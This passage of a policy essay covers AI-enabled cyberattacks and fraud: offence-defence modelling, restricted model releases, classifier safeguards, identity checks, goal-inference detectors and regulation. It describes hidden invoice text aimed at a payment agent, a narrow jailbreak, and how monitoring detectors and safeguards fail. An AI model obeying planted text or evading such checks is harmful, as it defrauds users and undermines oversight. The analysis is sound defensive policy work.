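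Whether the attack succeeds may depend largely on how much freedom the customer gave the agent. The customer might let it pay only known suppliers at verified bank details, or anyone who sends a plausible invoice. If the bank or the agent's software enforces the narrower permission, the hidden text achieves nothing. With this limit, the customer has to spend a minute verifying the new details whenever a supplier really does change banks.

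### Why attack may gain first and defence later

When attackers and defenders both get better tools, the effects do not necessarily cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, can shift when both sides increase their efforts by the same proportion.

Their model of cyberattacks concerns "zero days", flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, where neither number is larger than N. If both search independently, the attacker can expect to end up with

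A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. The first term is what the attacker finds, and the fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them.

If there are ten flaws to find and both sides put in equal effort, each might find one at first. The attacker's flaw is probably not the one the defender found, so the attacker expects to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the attacker expects 2.5 usable flaws, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides helps the attacker until each side has found half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort.

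Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. In software, they amount to the following:

- A flaw that the defender has fully dealt with is of almost no use to the attacker.
- With enough effort, the defender can deal with every flaw.
- At some lower level of effort, the attacker is likely to find something that the defender has missed.
- One usable flaw is enough for the attack to achieve something, and an attacker with none achieves almost nothing.

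The cyberattack model also leaves out flaws added during the search. Programmers add new ones all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than they appear. The model also leaves out overlap between the flaws each side finds, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show favours defence. If both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the attacker will have fewer left to exploit. Defenders can gain a further advantage by searching first, which was the idea behind Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

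The second condition is doubtful for scams. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave deception to future work, but it resembles their case of a ship firing missiles to intercept incoming ones. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so doubling the number of missiles on both sides doubles the number of hits on the ship. Similarly, if a fraudster sends 10,000 messages, a filter stops 90% of them, and one in a thousand of the rest deceives someone, there is one victim. With ten times as many messages and ten times as much filtering, there are ten victims. To get back to one, the defender would need a second, independent filter that also stops 90%, which would bring the total to twenty times the original amount of filtering. A bank that checks every payment may do better, because the thief has to get the money out somewhere. But fraudsters do not run out of ways to deceive people, whereas hackers might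 run out of flaws in a program.

### Proofs, patches and slow repairs

Defenders may be able to catch up through formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has some property. Such proofs have taken experts so long to write that few programs have them. AI models that can write the proofs could make them much faster to produce.

A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error rules out every flaw of that kind, including those no attacker has thought of yet. A defender who only searches for flaws can never know whether any remain. For memory errors, such a proof meets Garfinkel and Dafoe's second condition.

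The proof guarantees only the property it states, under the conditions it assumes. A company could run a program with such a proof and still leave a password where anyone can find it. If proofs became easier to produce, it would be more plausible that defenders will eventually gain the advantage over attackers for some kinds of flaw, but such proofs would probably have prevented few of the autumn's break-ins, which relied on familiar weaknesses.

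The model leaves out the problem of known flaws because it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. In reality, after the software maker finds a flaw and issues a patch, every customer still has to install it. Replacing D with D/2 adjusts the model for a customer who installs only half of the patches. The table compares this customer with one who installs every patch, assuming ten flaws and equal efforts by the attacker and the software maker.

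| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws: customer installs every patch | Usable flaws: customer installs half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

The same improvement in tools can make one organisation safe and leave another worse off. As the tools improve, the danger to a careful customer rises and then disappears, while the danger to a less careful one only rises.

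Installing every patch at once can also cause disruption. Johnson reports that a series of outages in the United States appears to result partly from the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. A hospital may reasonably wait for a quiet night to install a patch that will take its records offline for an hour, even though it could be attacked in the meantime. Attackers don't face that choice. They lose little if their agent crashes a stranger's server, but a defender who lets an agent change a live system may shut down their own business. The NCSC's David Chismon considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

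Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the undergrowth. Organisations that replace neglected systems, before or after an attack, may end up more secure, but those that cannot afford to replace them may suffer the damage without that benefit.

### Who bears the losses

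Large firms with good security staff have the best prospects. They can install patches within hours, use agents to test their own systems and benefit early from verified software. They still depend on suppliers, as the companies that used KARTE discovered, and they pay for the extra staff and the outages. But the attacks of autumn 2026 mostly relied on weaknesses that such firms know how to remove.

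Many small firms used to be protected because attacking them wasn't worth an expert's time. Cheap agents remove that protection without giving the firm anyone to install patches. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, a description that fits a firm with an old server and no IT department. Such a firm could move its data to a cloud service that installs patches for all its customers. This would probably make it safer on most days, but any break-in at the service would affect it too.

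Households are often harmed by other people's decisions. A shop that saves money on security bears only part of the loss when thieves copy its customers' addresses. Customers bear the rest, and they can do little about it because they can't inspect the shop's computers. Households also face fraud directly. An agent may help them spot scams, but until the refund rules are clearer, they also risk bearing the loss when the agent is fooled.

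Poorer countries may suffer the most harm relative to their means. Attackers can reach them from anywhere with models that cost almost nothing, and organisations there generally have fewer specialists and less money to replace old systems. Having less to steal used to give them some protection, but it protects them less when an attempt costs £5. This is mostly inference, because the main counts and warnings come from Britain, Japan and the United States, and the attack in Argentina is a single case.

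## Who should have access, and which controls work

Suppose two small companies test other firms' computers for security weaknesses, and an AI developer lets only one of them use its best model. Criminals cannot pass the developer's checks, so the limit protects the public. It also gives the admitted company an advantage over its rival, which may be just as honest. This unfairness arises because nobody has a limit that perfectly separates criminals from everyone else.

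Deciding who should have access became a practical problem in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to a restricted model, while OpenAI vetted security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Security companies now compete for developers' approval to use such models, as well as on talent, data and infrastructure.

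### Wide release or restriction

In July 2026 Nvidia and 24 other companies signed an open letter in support of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that such models strengthen cybersecurity and speed up innovation. When anyone can download a model, many firms can sell access to it, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. Thousands of people can search for software flaws, including volunteers who maintain small programs that large companies neglect. No single company or government can decide who may use the technology.

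OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter later. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and many signatories want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia also benefits, because anyone who runs a model on their own machines needs chips.

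Anthropic is the most prominent company to have held back a model as too dangerous for general use, though it also has a commercial interest in this position because it sells closed models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a policy institute that doesn't sell models, urges governments to treat such capabilities as a national security risk. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Releasing a model too early may therefore be a permanent mistake, while releasing it too late delays its benefits by some months and gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can search it with the same tool.

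Both sides can accept most of this and still disagree about timing. Restricting access does little good if criminals will soon have a similar model anyway, or if defenders make few repairs in the meantime.

### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to eleven partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, and promised another $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a widely used video program, in a line of code that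 automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

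Choosing partners by the number of people who depend on them is a sensible way to allocate 200 places. A clinic that will never get access still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, as long as the clinic installs the patch. But a regional hospital that wrote its own booking system gets no help with that system, and a small security firm still has to compete with rivals that have access, such as CrowdStrike. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. At most one in a thousand of them had access at that point.

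By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the slow work was checking, reporting and repairing them. Suppose software makers can fix 250 a week and attackers get a similar model after 26 weeks. The makers will have fixed 6,500 of the 10,000, leaving 3,500 for attackers to find. At 400 a week, they would have fixed them all. A head start is therefore more useful if someone also pays for repairs. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits that Anthropic created in August for open-source developers who fix flaws. CyberScoop cites a report in which three security organisations still described defenders as "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

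### Was the model worth restricting?

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, two abilities that Anthropic's announcement had combined. Exploiting a flaw means working out the exact input that makes the program crash or obey the attacker.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute also found a clear advance. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of its simulated networks in three out of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

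The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantages over earlier models were that it generally raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

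An attacker has to exploit a flaw after finding it, while a defender can repair it without exploiting it. If a developer lets an agent find and repair flaws but not exploit them, honest users lose much less than attackers do. They still lose the ability to confirm with a working exploit that a flaw is real, so they may spend time investigating false alarms.

### A general release and a recall

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they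 would flag some harmless requests.

The switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate probably varies widely between users, since a biologist may encounter the classifiers every day while a novelist may never notice them. With the safeguards in place, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

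Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching the models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic believed the cause was a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It considered the results minor and said other public models could produce them. This is only Anthropic's account, but it shows how hard it is to separate defensive from offensive use, because an attacker can use a list of repairs to find the weaknesses in the code.

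The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release. The episode supports both sides of the debate. The government could stop a model it thought dangerous only because Anthropic had kept the weights. For the same reason, one letter cut off customers around the world who had done nothing wrong, and American organisations regained access first. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

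### What open-weight models do to a restriction

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by some months. Withholding a model therefore delays criminals' access to its abilities but does not prevent it.

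Persuading one more company to hold back would not change this much. A wide range of Chinese organisations develop open-weight models, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. Lawful demand is also growing. Among firms that pay for AI, the share using platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to spending data from Ramp, a business payments company, cited by Fortune (2026). Actual use is probably higher, because spending data miss firms that download a model and run it themselves. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese models, The Record reported in November, citing two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives who want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

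The White House reportedly prefers bans on particular Chinese models to a ban on all of them. A ban might protect a power company from a model with a hidden weakness, but it would do little to prevent misuse. Honest firms such as DoorDash would obey it and pay more for their agents, while a fraud ring that had already downloaded the cheaper model would keep using it.

Restricting access to an ability makes most sense while it is well ahead of what downloadable models can do and defenders are using the time to prepare. Exploit development was that far ahead in April 2026. Downloadable models could already write scam emails, so restricting the newest models will not take that ability away from fraudsters.

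### Identity checks

Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has sorted security work into three tiers above ordinary access.

| Access | Who can have it |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Anyone. Users can find and patch flaws in their own code, but classifiers may interrupt work such as testing exploits |
| Defense | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan |
| Red Team | Organisations only |
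| Specialized | Organisations only, after an in-depth review with the US government |

Anthropic asks applicants to describe their work, prove who they are and attest to their own security. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. For some features it requires a passport or driving licence and a live selfie, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

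These checks make it harder for a banned user to come back under another name, and they give the police someone to look for. They work less well against a thief who takes over an approved account, which is presumably why Anthropic also requires strong login security. They also don't show what a user intends to do, and most people who might pad an insurance claim have valid documents and no criminal record.

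The programme disadvantages honest applicants with unusual circumstances. A freelancer who lives on bug bounties can get only the lowest of the three tiers, however skilled they are. A security firm in a country with an intrusive government may be refused because of that country's laws. These applicants can still repair their own code with the tools available to ordinary users, so the programme excludes them from only part of the work.

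### How a user's goal can be inferred

Identity checks also let providers connect what one person does in different sessions. The dishonest dispatcher asked which customers had paused their deliveries and asked for a route between some addresses, and each request looked harmless on its own. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that a user spreads over many requests. It says that it will not train models on the data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it.

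To judge the two requests together, an observer can use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The left side is how likely a goal is once the observer has seen the actions. It depends on how common the goal is and how likely someone with that goal is to act this way. Suppose one dispatcher in 10,000 is planning burglaries, and that a burglar is 30 times as likely as an honest dispatcher to make both requests. The chance that a dispatcher who makes both is a burglar rises from 0.01% to about 0.3%, so the dispatcher is still almost certainly honest despite the strong evidence.

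The difficult part is estimating P(actions | goal). One method is to run a planner for each possible goal and see which goal produces the observed actions. This works badly if the planner is perfect, because a person who takes a wrong turn will seem to want something else. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore models people as planners who search a limited number of possibilities, carry out part of a plan, and then plan again.

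Their program starts with many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with the beginning of a plan. Whenever the person acts, the program extends each plan by a step where needed and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action. It occasionally drops the unlikely ones and tries variations on the rest. In one maze, a character wastes its only key on a door and can no longer reach the blue gem. The program still infers that the character wanted the blue gem, as a human observer would.

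In a simulated computer network, the program observed an attacker's actions and ranked 20 possible goals, such as stealing data from particular servers, by likelihood. It ranked the true goal first in 65% of cases after a quarter of the actions, and in 87% after half of them. Random guessing would have been right 5% of the time. However, all 20 goals were attacks, and the program treated them as equally likely at the start. It only had to identify an attacker's goal, which is much easier than telling whether a user is an attacker. It also needed a complete list of possible goals, which nobody could write for the users of a general agent.

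Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hoped that programs that infer people's goals would help machines assist people whose plans go wrong. They also thought it "highly likely" that governments, armies and the security industry would adopt mature versions for surveillance or manipulation. They asked readers to consider who would use a seemingly harmless program that looks for suspicious intent, given that the police already watch and imprison some marginalised groups more than others. Goal inference is dual use, since an employer could also use it to find out which workers are thinking of forming a union.

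### A million users and a hundred criminals

Suppose an agent has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are criminals. A detector catches 95% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest users | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is a criminal. The detector is accurate about each person, but honest users so outnumber criminals that its small error rate still makes most alarms false. For half its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag only about one honest user in 10,500.

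Human reviewers could examine each case. At 20 minutes a case, the 10,094 flagged users would take one person about 84 working weeks, and the reviewers would read the private conversations of 9,999 people who had done nothing wrong. A second detector of the same quality would reduce the list to about 90 criminals and 100 honest users, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two programs that read the same conversation will tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging a crime novelist.

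Watching only the users who ask for help with exploits works better. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, including 80 of the criminals. The same detector would flag 76 criminals and 99 honest users. It would miss the 20 criminals who never ask about exploits, but 99 false alarms are far easier to deal with than 9,999.

The consequences for flagged users matter as much as the error rate. If honest users who are flagged get answers from a slightly weaker model, hindering 95 criminals may justify 9,999 false alarms. It does not if those users lose accounts they need for work or the company reports them to the police. Developers can therefore use sensitive detectors for mild responses, but should require much stronger evidence for severe ones. They should also let people appeal and check whether false alarms affect some groups more often, such as users who write in a second language.

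None of this reaches a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home, where no company sees the conversation.

### Rules on developers

Laws can target the companies that build agents or the harm that people do with agents. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly target the companies.

Under the AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks and protect the model weights from theft. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that a voluntary code of practice details these duties. It lists four risks that every such provider must assess, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and suggests measures such as access controls and staged release. Gardhouse and colleagues find these measures promising for keeping the most capable agents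 from malicious users, but of little help once someone has access. Businesses that deploy agents have much lighter duties, although they choose which tools and permissions an agent gets.

The two American laws rely on disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also requires published frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A fraud ring that used an agent to steal $2,000 from each of 5,000 pensioners would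 take $10 million, which is 1% of the damage threshold.

All three laws put their main duties on a few companies that regulators can find. This makes the laws practical to enforce, but it also means they do little about a small firm that adapts an open model for scammers. They also barely address who gets to use agents. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the AI Act deals with fair access mostly in non-binding provisions.

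### Rules on outcomes

Fraud is a crime whether the offender uses a leading model, an open one or a telephone. Competition law prohibits price-fixing by any method, and someone whose agent carelessly injures another person may have to pay damages. These rules do not become outdated when a new model appears, and they do not restrict honest users.

But they work only after the harm is done, and only if someone can identify the culprit. Suppose a fraud brings in £5,000 and the police catch one fraudster in a hundred. A fine would have to exceed £500,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average, and few fraudsters could pay it. If agents make fraud cheaper to attempt and harder to trace, the same penalties deter less. Rules that depend on intention or agreement are also hard to apply to the trading and pricing agents described earlier.

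| Harm | Rules on developers | Rules on outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack on a power grid with a leading model | May prevent it through testing and safeguards | Too late, and the attacker may be abroad |
| Ordinary fraud with an open-weight model | Mostly miss it | Apply, if the police find the fraudster |
| Tacit collusion between pricing agents | Mostly miss it | Mostly miss it without an agreement |
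| Losing a lawful negotiation to a better agent | Miss it | Miss it |

A legislature could combine the approaches by making developers pay part of the losses when they neglect reasonable precautions. Developers would then have a reason to prevent frauds too small for the catastrophe laws to cover, but also to turn away customers who bring in little money and some risk, such as a freelancer or a small firm abroad. For developers of open-weight models, who cannot monitor how people use them, broad liability might amount to a ban. Rules for banks avoid some of these problems because they apply whichever model the thief used.

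### Public agents, minimum quality and open standards

No law prohibits having a better agent than the person on the other side. If the resulting inequality is a problem, governments have to change who has agents or what agents can win.

A government could provide agents to the public. At today's entry price of $20 a month, giving one to ten million households would cost $2.4 billion a year, or $240 each. A family that used it to claim $400 in benefits it was owed would more than cover the cost, but a family with nothing to claim might not. A narrower agent for benefits, taxes and consumer disputes would be cheaper and would focus on tasks where a basic agent is good enough, but it would often have to argue against the government that paid for it. A body with its own budget, run like a legal aid service, could be more trustworthy than a ministry that saves money when people don't claim. That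 body would also hold sensitive records about millions of people, making it an attractive target.

People often cannot tell when their agent bargains badly, and a guaranteed minimum quality would address this. A regulator could test agents on standard negotiations and publish the results, or forbid companies to sell agents that fail. Publishing is cheaper and leaves people free to choose a weak agent for simple tasks. A strict minimum might end some free services, leaving people who now have a poor agent with none.

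A minimum also helps less in a contest than it appears to. In the earlier dispute over a sum of 100, the tenant netted 4 against a landlord with a fourfold advantage. If a public agent cut that advantage to twofold, the tenant would net 11. The landlord could then buy a better agent and restore the old ratio, so the minimum would have to keep rising. Changing the contest can be cheaper than repeatedly raising the minimum. A city that allocates subsidised flats by lottery gives applicants no reason to polish their applications, much as batch auctions would give trading firms little reason to pay for speed.

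Open standards would help people use the agents they already have. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an authenticated agent instead. The agent would declare its purpose and who authorized it, and the website would disclose how it treats agents. The website could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only with the mildest measure that works. For example, if agents overloaded a shop's servers, the shop could limit how many pages each agent opened per minute instead of banning them all.

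American courts have so far given websites more power than that. In 2000 a court stopped a company from using a program to collect eBay's auction listings, although the program accounted for about 1.5% of the site's traffic.

The proposal would make it easier to tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot, but the agent's declaration would also let a shop recognise the customer and adjust its prices. Criminals would also try to pass off their agents as authorised, so websites would have to check credentials and revoke any that were stolen. Large retailers could afford this more easily than small shops, which might need less demanding rules.
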